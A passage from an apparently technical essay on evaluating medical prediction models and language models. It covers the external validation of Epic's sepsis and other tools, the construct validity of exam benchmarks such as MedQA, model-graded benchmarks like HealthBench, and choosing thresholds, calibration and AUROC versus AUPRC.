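Some of the random tasks were meaningful, including death within one day on MIMIC-IV and death within 90 days on NWICU. None of these rankings can show whether an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting the arrival of a laboratory result is any guide to how well a model would detect kidney injury, or whether a doctor could use the prediction.

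Pollet and McDermott list other limits. They used only two databases, both of hospital and intensive care records. Ten tasks per set are too few to describe the range of possible tasks, and the algorithms are a small selection from 49 candidates and a few additions. They didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, and they focused on AUROC. They call their conclusions across databases preliminary.

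### Why an arbitrary task can still rank methods correctly

Evidence from image recognition supports the same conclusion. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, but with the same 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each in size. They chose arbitrary classes that are not in ImageNet and collected images from the web by matching captions to class names, and no human checked the labels. They then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch, giving each the same tuning budget so that they could not adjust the results towards the known ranking.

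The nine architectures finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were much lower, roughly 40 to 60 per cent compared with 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet, but each one's improvement over the oldest architecture was almost the same on both datasets. These architectures span about a decade of progress, and the gaps between many of them are large. Medical papers usually compare methods that are much closer together, which makes their order less stable. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against extending the result to benchmarks that measure what a model can do.

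A simple calculation shows why bad labels can leave a ranking intact. Suppose a share $e_1$ of the patients labelled positive don't have the condition, a share $e_0$ of those labelled negative do have it, and the errors are unrelated to anything the models can see. Then:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - e_1 - e_0)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a fifth of the positive labels are wrong and all the negative ones are correct, a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.82, and one with 0.80 scores 0.74. The ranking is still right, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so a researcher needs more patients to detect it.

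The calculation fails if one method can predict the errors, as the potassium detector could after learning which wards code thoroughly. Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025) make the same distinction more generally in *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models*, arguing that comparisons of methods under controlled conditions can remain valid despite a distortion that is independent of the models, but that assessing one finished model requires a valid absolute score. Their synthetic experiments show that confusing the two purposes can reverse the ranking of methods.

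This explains why some of the faults described earlier changed the ranking and others did not. The leaked angina diagnosis in the American health survey raised the scores of all ten models by about the same amount, and their order barely changed. Counting back from the onset of sepsis helped some tree-based algorithms far more than logistic regression, and the order of the tree-based algorithms reversed. A researcher can't assume that a flaw is harmless just because every method was tested with it.

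Equal training conditions also seem to matter. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that language model rankings disagree strongly across benchmarks, even benchmarks for similar tasks, but align much better when researchers first train every model on the task. Pollet and McDermott trained all their algorithms on each task, which probably helped to keep the rankings stable. Their result can't be assumed to hold for finished models with different training histories.

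In the essay *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argues that a benchmark can rank methods correctly even when its scores are wrong. But the ranking also needs to be checked, because training aimed at the benchmark, or scores that have reached the ceiling, can change the order. For a medical benchmark, one way to check is to repeat the comparison on a second set of tasks and a second database and report how many pairs of methods switch order.

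### The case for clinical tasks

Random tasks can save effort in choosing a method, but they give little information about which diseases the method is worth using for. *FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025), another version of the Columbia comparison of foundation models described in the discussion of baselines, starts from researchers' disagreement over whether these models are clinically useful. A generator that discards tasks with fewer than 150 positive cases would tend to leave out outcomes as rare as those in its stroke and leukaemia tasks. Pretraining had helped little on those tasks, but doctors might most want to know how well a pretrained model predicts such rare outcomes.

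The two studies also reached different rankings for MOTOR. Pang and colleagues found that it beat the best tabular baseline on MIMIC-IV, while in the comparison of twelve algorithms it did worse than boosted trees on every clinical task from the same database. Both studies come from Columbia and share an author, Pollet, but they used different tasks and implementations, either of which could explain the reversal. This single case suggests that rankings are easier to reproduce within one carefully controlled experiment than between two.

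A sensible compromise is to compare models on random tasks first, because these are easy to create and hard to cherry-pick, and then use clinical tasks to find where the winner fails. Pollet and McDermott propose a similar two-stage approach. Random tasks can also test an explanation of why a method works, because the program that generates them can vary the prediction horizon freely. MEDS-EIC-AR learns to predict the next event and MOTOR learns to predict the time until events occur, so MOTOR's relative performance should improve as the horizon lengthens. It did on NWICU, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On MIMIC-IV the correlation was 0.48 and not significant.

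### The same model in different hospitals

A ranking of methods can hold across hospitals because researchers retrain each method on local data. But a hospital that buys a finished model often gets one trained on other hospitals' patients. Pang and colleagues found that a foundation model pretrained at Stanford did worse at Columbia than one trained there.

The best evidence on commercial models comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which covers 22 studies that tested Epic's prediction tools on more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. It pools the AUROCs for the five tools with more than one study. The range in the last column covers individual sites and patient groups.

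| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis, original model | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Death within the following months (End-of-Life Care Index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

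The deterioration score did about as well as Epic reported. The sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools did worse, with pooled confidence intervals entirely below Epic's. For every tool, at least 93 per cent of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies, not chance, so the pooled average is a poor forecast for any one hospital. Even within the Yale New Haven system, the deterioration score's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals.

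The choice of patients explains part of the variation. The end-of-life index had an AUROC of 0.82 among adults aged 65 or older in one health system, but 0.73 among patients with metastatic cancer and 0.71 among cancer patients in hospital. In a general population, many people are obviously healthy and easy to rank below the dying. There are few such easy comparisons when everyone has advanced cancer, so the same model gets a lower AUROC. The lowest readmission result, 0.51, likewise came from a narrow group of 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital.

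The sepsis figure of 0.65 rests on only three studies. One, by Lyons and colleagues, supplied nine of the eleven results, all from hospitals in one network, and the other two results came from the University of Michigan. An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies had mostly tested first-generation models and that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each site. This is a fair reply, though in making it the spokesperson conceded that the original model varied from site to site.

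Among the nine networked hospitals, the two with the highest sepsis rates, about 12 per cent, had the lowest AUROCs, at 0.54 and 0.56. The two with the lowest rates, 4.0 and 4.8 per cent, both had AUROCs of 0.72. AUROC does not depend directly on how common an outcome is, so the sepsis rate is probably a marker for something else that makes prediction harder, such as having sicker patients who are hard to tell apart.

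Wong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested Epic's newer model at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own records:

| Health system | AUROC | Patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Score that catches 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 5.9% | 38.9% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 7.1% | 44.2% | 29 |
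| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.7% | 71.5% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 2.2% | 60.3% | 35 |

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients bring with them than the more complex ones that develop during a stay. The two systems with lower AUROCs are also large referral centres with more complicated patients, and four systems are too few to separate these explanations. The last column shows that a threshold copied from another hospital can be badly wrong. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases.

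The newer model beat the original one at all four health systems and at every threshold, so the order of the two models held even though the scores varied. Comparing the models on the same patients also measures progress better than comparing the newer model's 0.82 to 0.92 with the pooled 0.65 from the meta-analysis. On these patients the original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and its highest score was well above any in the meta-analysis, presumably because many of the patients made only short emergency visits. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the new algorithm and how much from local tuning, because no system ran the newer model untuned.

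A model's score doesn't always drop much at a new hospital. Researchers tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University, at a second health system in 2025. Wong and colleagues cite that test and note that the reported AUROCs of Sepsis Watch and two similar models are generally higher than those of Epic's newer model. But those figures come from different patients, so they don't establish which model a hospital should choose.

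### Changes over time

A model can also get worse in the hospital where it was developed. New drugs, a new laboratory machine or a different mix of patients can change how the inputs relate to the outcome. Patel and colleagues list such changes, along with differences between patients and overfitting to the original data, as possible reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and those from other evaluations. Pooled results can't separate these causes because most of the studies tested the model both in a new place and at a later time. Separating them requires repeated tests of one unchanged model in one hospital.

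Using a model can change the data as well. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as infected only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition, and the alert looks correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the newer model arrived, and found no significant difference. But all four systems already had alerts from the original model, so any effect of having alerts at all would have been present in both periods. Their data also began as soon as the newer model went live, so its later performance is unknown.

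Patel and colleagues recommend that a hospital first run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, and then budget for continued monitoring. Staff receive no alerts during the silent run, so the model can't change the outcomes it is predicting. Once the model is live, the hospital can no longer see what would have happened without it, so it needs to save the silent results for comparison.

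### Whether a model should have to work everywhere

Futoma and colleagues argue that a health-care model that works very well in one hospital is useful there even if it fails elsewhere, so most of this variation would not trouble them. Part of the model's accuracy may come from local habits, such as when nurses take extra measurements or which patients doctors send for a scan. Developers who insist on a model that works everywhere may have to remove these signals and end up with one that is mediocre in every hospital. The results from Columbia, where the local foundation model beat the one from Stanford, fit this argument.

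The argument is strong for finished models but much weaker for methods. A paper that recommends a new way to build models is recommending it for use in other hospitals, so it needs evidence from more than one. That evidence can come from using the method to train a new model at each hospital, as Pollet and McDermott did.

Testing a model in other hospitals is also useful when it will only be used in one. If it performs much worse elsewhere, the developers have reason to check whether it depends on staff behaviour instead of illness. Staff behaviour also changes over time within a hospital. A model that relies on one unit's practice of ordering lactate tests could fail when the unit adopts a new protocol, even if the patient population stays the same.

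Relying on local models also favours hospitals with plenty of data. Epic recommends tuning its newer sepsis model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department encounters. A hospital with 10,000 a year would need three and a half years of records, and the oldest might describe care it no longer gives. For such a hospital, a model built elsewhere may be the only realistic choice, and evidence from similar hospitals would help more than a high score from where the model was built.

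## Replacing exam questions when the system is a language model

A hospital that adopts a language model also gets a finished product that someone else trained. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and respond in text. The same model may draft a discharge letter, explain a blood test and suggest a diagnosis, so no single AUROC can describe its performance. Researchers have mostly tested language models on exam questions written for future doctors.

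### How licensing questions became the standard test

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60 per cent used public benchmarks built from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). For example, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) used MedQA in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* to test GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Google's Med-PaLM became known for its results on a collection that included licensing questions, according to *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support*.

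Exams were convenient because the questions and answers already existed, a computer could mark them, and everyone knew what it meant for a person to pass. Some evidence supports that meaning for people, since researchers have studied how USMLE scores relate to later professional success. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the scores mean the same thing for a language model.

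The writer of an exam question also does much of a doctor's work in advance. One item in HeadQA, another multiple-choice set, describes a six-year-old boy with diarrhoea and abdominal pain whose stool contains a packet of parasite eggs in a transparent membrane. Somebody has already examined the boy, thought of parasites, ordered the right test and left out everything irrelevant. The examiner has also narrowed the treatments to four drugs and guaranteed that one is correct. In a clinic, the doctor might start with only a parent's report that the boy's tummy hurts.

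These exams now leave the best models little room to improve. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) already reported a top accuracy of about 99 per cent on MedQA. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open evaluation project, ran eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on eight shortlisted benchmarks. It dropped three benchmarks of medical knowledge as saturated because the top three models scored at least 85 out of 100 on each.

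### Testing a benchmark against patients' records

Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers should test a benchmark before they use it to test models. They borrow the concept of construct validity from psychology, where it means the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Nobody can measure depression as directly as temperature, so psychologists check a depression questionnaire against other evidence. They ask whether its scores agree with a psychiatrist's diagnosis (criterion validity), whether its questions cover the full range of symptoms (content validity), and whether differences in scores come from differences in depression rather than something else. Alaa and colleagues applied all three checks to MedQA, using records from a large academic hospital.

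For the first check, they took the correct answer to each MedQA question, which was a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten doctors' notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on the questions and on the matched cases, and calculated:

$$\alpha = \Pr(\text{correct on the real case} \mid \text{correct on the MedQA question})$$

If MedQA predicted performance perfectly, $\alpha$ would be close to 1. The last column below is not in their paper but follows from their figures, assuming that every question counts equally:

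| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, MedQA answer right ($\alpha$) | Real cases, MedQA answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

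Every model did worse on the real cases, where it had no list of answers to choose from. Only nine of the 21 pairs of models ranked in the same order on both tests, and six of those nine included Orpomed, which came last on both. GPT-4 came second on MedQA and second to last on the real cases. It often declined to answer the real cases, so its low score may partly reflect caution.

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct MedQA answer is a weak predictor of performance on real cases, because $\alpha$ is only slightly higher than each model's overall accuracy on them. That comparison understates MedQA's value, since the overall accuracy already includes the cases whose questions the model got right. Comparing the last two columns is fairer. For PMY MedLlama, $0.36 = 0.75 \times 0.45 + 0.25 \times 0.09$, so the model was about five times as likely to get a real case right if it had answered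 the matching question correctly. For four of the seven models, the ratio was more than two. Some of this difference may arise because common diseases are easier in both settings. MedQA therefore measures some knowledge that carries over to patients, but it poorly predicted which of these models would do best on them.

The content check compared the medical concepts in MedQA with those in real notes. Real notes contained far more concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision at hand, while MedQA focused too much on diagnosis and too little on treatment.

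The experiment is a proof of concept that used a few models, which are now old. Its matching is crude, because two patients on the same drug may have little else in common. But other hospitals could copy the procedure without sharing any data. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run public benchmarks alongside their own records and publish only the validity scores, so that researchers could rank benchmarks as they now rank models.

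### Changing the question but not the medicine

Another way to find out what an exam measures is to change its format and see whether the model still answers correctly. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A model that had worked out the original answer should reject the remaining options and choose the new one.

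All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each gave between 18 and 25 fewer correct answers.

Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns, but some of it probably occurs because the altered questions are harder even for someone who reasons well. Answering them requires ruling out every remaining option, not just recognising the best one. The study didn't test doctors on the altered questions, so it can't show how much of the drop is specific to language models.

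The six models date from early 2025 or before. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least, so the effect may well be smaller in today's models. However, the next generation was still sensitive to format. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models and found that the order of the options influenced answers, mainly in smaller models but also in Grok 4.

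A simpler test for questions about medical images is to delete the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with questions from two medical journals. On the *JAMA* questions, GPT-5 scored 86.6 per cent with the images and 82.9 per cent without them. On the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, its score fell from 80.9 to 67.6 per cent.

Many of these questions include a description of the patient, so a good doctor might also answer some without the image. Gu and colleagues therefore picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without it. Guessing would give 20 per cent. These are GPT-5's scores:

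| Version of the 175 questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the images, GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high as guessing would, but not once the wrong options no longer gave clues to the answer. It may have remembered published questions, or learned which wrong options examiners tend to pair with each diagnosis. GPT-4o scored 3.4 per cent without the images because it usually declined to answer. A hospital would want a model to decline in that situation, but the benchmark counted it as a failure.

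The effect persisted in models from late 2025. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their original accuracy, and often described the missing images. These percentages include lucky guesses, which matter a lot on one benchmark's yes-or-no questions. They also hide differences between models. On one medical set, GPT-5.1 answered 44 per cent of questions correctly without images and 66 per cent with them, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 38 per cent correctly without images and 78 per cent with them.

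In another experiment from the same study, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model that was given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. A high score on the benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model can interpret X-rays. Chest X-ray classifiers learned similar shortcuts, but here the clues were in the wording of the questions.

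To repair the benchmarks, the team deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then swapped ranks on two of the three benchmarks, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three.

Deleting every question that any of three models answers correctly without the image is too aggressive a filter to give meaningful absolute scores. With five options, three models guessing independently would get at least one answer right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49 per cent, of the questions, so the filter would delete about half of a sound benchmark. It also keeps questions whose text points to a wrong answer. On one cleaned benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent with the images, which is worse than guessing. It would be better to report scores with and without the image, along with the score for guessing.

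### When members of the public ask the questions

Exams also leave out the person who uses the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and chose a response ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they had considered. One group could use any source they normally would, and mostly used search engines and the National Health Service website. The other three groups had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+.

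When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better at choosing care than the group without a chatbot, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

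In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, and participants often left it out of their final answer. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

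Neither of the usual tests would have revealed this problem. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. For every combination of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than participants' success rate at naming a condition. In some cases, the exam score was above 80 per cent and the success rate below 20 per cent. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the participants, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

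The study took place in autumn 2024, and its participants were imagining an illness. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models would help real users more. Newer models know more medicine, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem in the study. A model that asked better questions might narrow the gap. Models still seem weak at this, at least in conversations with clinicians. For seven of the ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed*, gathering and clarifying information was the worst of eight skills.

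### What consumer health benchmarks contain

Researchers increasingly use benchmarks of realistic health questions in place of exams, but realistic wording does not guarantee a realistic mix of problems. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, who all work for Apple, classified 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks, using GPT-5.2 to label most of them. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 80 and found 97 per cent of the labels reasonable.

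Laboratory results appeared in 5.2 per cent of the questions, imaging reports in 3.8 per cent and text copied from a medical record in 0.6 per cent, or 110 questions. So a benchmark score is weak evidence of whether a model can explain a discharge summary that a patient pastes into it. Only 5.5 per cent of questions concerned managing a chronic disease, which is the main reason for 39 per cent of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions, and only nine of those were in the newer benchmarks, which consist of chatbot conversations and data from wearable devices.

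The comparison with doctors' visits is loose, because people may not ask a chatbot about the same things they see a doctor about. The team also removed 1,327 questions that seemed to come from health professionals, who may be more likely to paste in a record. A gap in the benchmarks does not show that models do badly on the missing topics, and Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that nobody can tell from these benchmarks. They suggest that every benchmark should come with a description of its questions, as a clinical trial reports who took part.

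### What replaced the exams, and who marks the answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known replacement. The model writes the next reply in each of 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, typically 11 per conversation. Another language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the points for those criteria add up to its score.

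Adding up points lets good features make up for bad ones. Suppose a reply can earn ten points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and ten more for a clear explanation, a friendly tone and sensible follow-up advice. A reply that does everything except mention the ambulance gets half marks. Averages also hide unreliable behaviour. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models' worst-case scores on HealthBench were about a third lower than their average scores.

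Bedi and colleagues object in *MedHELM* that HealthBench favours long, cautious answers and does not test the back-and-forth a clinician would expect from an assistant. HealthBench also no longer distinguishes well between models. In the *InclusionMed* test, eight models ranging from small to very large had scores with a standard deviation of at most 4 points.

*HealthBench Professional*, the successor to *HealthBench*, uses conversations that physicians wrote about advice on patients, documentation and medical research. It has 525 cases and adjusts scores for the length of the reply. In *InclusionMed*, the ten highest-ranked models had a median score of 69 on communicating with patients and 47 on medical calculations.

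MedHELM covers much more of the work in a hospital. Its developers listed 121 tasks in 22 groups with the help of 29 clinicians, and assembled 35 benchmarks so that every group had at least one. Twelve of the benchmarks use real hospital records that nobody had turned into a benchmark before. When a question has a fixed answer, a program checks the reply. For free text, three language models rate each reply from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average of the nine ratings.

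Using models as graders makes large open-ended tests affordable, but the evidence that it works is limited. Bedi and colleagues compared the three-model jury with clinicians on 56 replies, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43), but its confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes alone, the jury agreed with the clinicians less (0.31) than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.46). All three jurors were among the nine models the researchers ranked, so they graded their own answers.

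The same problem occurs in newer tests. In one part of *InclusionMed*, models diagnose 312 published hospital cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol is both the judge and one of the models tested. The judge for *HealthBench Professional* is another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. The two models with the highest average over these two tests are GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They may be the best models, but repeating the grading with a judge from another company would help show whether the choice of judge affected the ranking.

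Criteria written by physicians still require judgement. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example of "appropriately recommends urgent care", which leaves the judge to decide what is appropriate. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a test that uses health records, a language model also writes the criteria. Groups sometimes change the judge too. Warner and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual judge, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, so their scores may not be comparable with those of other groups.

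Tests that require a model to act are harder to pass with a fluent answer. In PhysicianBench, which is included in *InclusionMed*, a model works on 100 cases in a simulated record system, where it looks up information, enters orders and writes notes. It completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. The ten highest-ranked models passed 86 per cent of the checkpoints but completed only half of the cases, so scoring them by checkpoints would have made the same work look much better.

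Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at 62 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 61 and Gemini 4 Argon at 59. With 100 cases and one attempt at each, the standard error is about five points, so these results do not show which of the three is best. On a test of administrative work such as insurance approvals, the best models completed about 25 per cent of the tasks. Clinicians ranked this kind of paperwork high among the work they wanted automated.

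| Benchmark | Who or what marks it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | One model, using physicians' criteria | Follow-up by a real user; most work with records |
| *HealthBench Professional* | One model, using physicians' criteria | Whether the clinician decides better |
| MedHELM | A program, or a jury of three models | Breadth within groups (15 of 22 have one benchmark); public access to 14 benchmarks |
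| PhysicianBench | Programs and written criteria | Repeated attempts; the staff who would check the work |

The replacements are also geographically biased. Of the *InclusionMed* tasks with an identifiable country, 94 per cent were set in the United States. None of its five benchmarks is mainly about helping patients or the public.

### What exams are still good for

Exam questions are cheap to grade. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran 172 open-source models on 326,000 medical questions, which would not be feasible if clinicians had to read the answers. Free-text answers are expensive to grade even when models do the grading. By MedHELM's estimates, running GPT-4o mini on all 35 benchmarks cost at most $39, while the jury of models that graded its free-text answers cost up to $766.

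Exam results are also easy to compare across research groups because everyone uses the same answer key, whereas two groups with different judges are in effect using different tests. The best models now score too high on MedQA for it to distinguish them, but the 61 models in Warner and colleagues' study averaged 78 per cent, so it is still useful for comparing the small models that a hospital might run on its own computers for privacy.

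The strongest argument for exams is that they set a minimum standard. Nobody should trust a model that doesn't know which drug treats a parasite. The matched cases from Alaa and colleagues support this use, since most models did much worse on real cases when they had failed the corresponding question. An exam can rule a model out, but it can't show that the model is ready for patients, as the British study illustrates, because its participants were using models that mostly passed.

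Published questions become less useful for testing as they enter the training data of new models. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa et al., 2026) addresses this with a benchmark that researchers can regenerate. Evaluators who use an existing exam can set the pass mark in advance, shuffle the options, remove the images in a second run and count refusals separately from wrong answers. The money saved can pay clinicians to write cases from the hospital's own records and to mark enough answers by hand to check whether a model judge agrees with them.

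## Measuring whether the predictions would improve decisions

Even if a language model passes an exam or a sepsis score reaches a high AUROC on local patients, we may still not know whether patients would be better off if staff acted on the output. Staff act on a risk score only when it crosses a threshold, so an evaluation meant to support a clinical claim has to examine which patients the model flags or misses at that threshold, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

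### Choosing the threshold

Van Calster and colleagues work through this choice for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. A common recommendation is to choose advanced over conservative surgery once the risk of cancer reaches 10 per cent. A surgeon who follows it accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. In general, acting at a risk of $p$ means accepting $(1-p)/p$ false alarms for each true one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for ADNEX between 5 per cent (19 false alarms per cancer) and 40 per cent (three false alarms for every two cancers), so experts can disagree widely even about a single operation.

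Evaluators often take the threshold from the data instead. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested Epic's newer sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. One of their thresholds was the score that best balanced sensitivity against specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged). Van Calster and colleagues object that this method implicitly puts the threshold at the average risk. Sepsis occurred in 2.9 per cent of the encounters, so a threshold at that risk would mean accepting about 33 false alarms per true one. That ratio may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a quick look at a patient's chart, but it comes from how common sepsis is rather than from a clinician's judgement.

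Fixing the sensitivity in advance has a similar problem. Wong and colleagues set it at 60 per cent, which made their four health systems easier to compare, but this produced nearly seven false alarms for every true one at the University of Michigan and about three at Oregon Health & Science University.

### Calibration

A threshold of 10 per cent makes sense only if the predicted risks are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the outcome happens. If a model predicts a 10 per cent risk for each of 1,000 patients, about 100 of them should have the outcome. If the true risks are twice the predicted ones, a doctor who means to act at a risk of 10 per cent will be acting at 20 per cent.

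The simplest check compares the total number of predicted and observed events. In the 894 women on whom Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, 434 tumours were malignant, 23 per cent more than the model predicted. A second check is the calibration slope, which is below 1 when predictions are too extreme and above 1 when they are too close to the average. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1. A model's predictions can also be too high for some patients and too low for others, and these errors may cancel out in a single number. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a calibration plot, which shows how often the outcome occurred at each level of predicted risk.

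Epic's sepsis scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk. When Dutta and colleagues treated the scores as risks, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about five percentage points, which is large when only 2.9 per cent of encounters involve sepsis. But a small gap would not have made the model useful, because a program that gave every patient a risk of 2.9 per cent would have no gap and still could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

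Poor calibration is usually easy to correct. Van Calster and colleagues fitted a simple correction to ADNEX's predictions, which brought the calibration plot closer to the ideal line and left the order of the patients and the AUROC unchanged. But accuracy and F1 at the 10 per cent threshold got worse. The corrected model caught more cancers and raised more false alarms. A surgeon who accepts nine false alarms per cancer would want this change, but accuracy and F1 don't reflect that preference. A researcher who chose between the two versions by F1 would have kept the poorly calibrated one. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues advise against F1, which was one of the three scores in the recent study of the 48-hour mortality task.

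A paper that only ranks methods can reasonably ignore calibration, since each hospital would have to recalibrate the final model anyway. But a hospital has to consider calibration if it shows predicted risks to doctors.

### AUROC or AUPRC for rare outcomes

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC when an outcome is rare, as most medical outcomes are. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 of the other 257 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

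McDermott and colleagues show that the two measures can be written in nearly the same form:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - \Pr(y=0)\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\Pr(\text{score}>t)}\right]$$

Here $t$ runs over the scores of the patients who have the outcome, $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the share of patients without the outcome who score above $t$, and $\Pr(y=0)$ is the share of all patients without it. AUPRC divides each false positive rate by the share of patients the model flags at that threshold. Few patients have very high scores, so a false alarm with a very high score lowers AUPRC much more than one with a lower score, whereas AUROC counts both equally.

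Suppose two of ten patients have the outcome, and the model ranks them second and sixth. The table shows what happens when a better model moves one of them up by one place, with average precision standing in for AUPRC:

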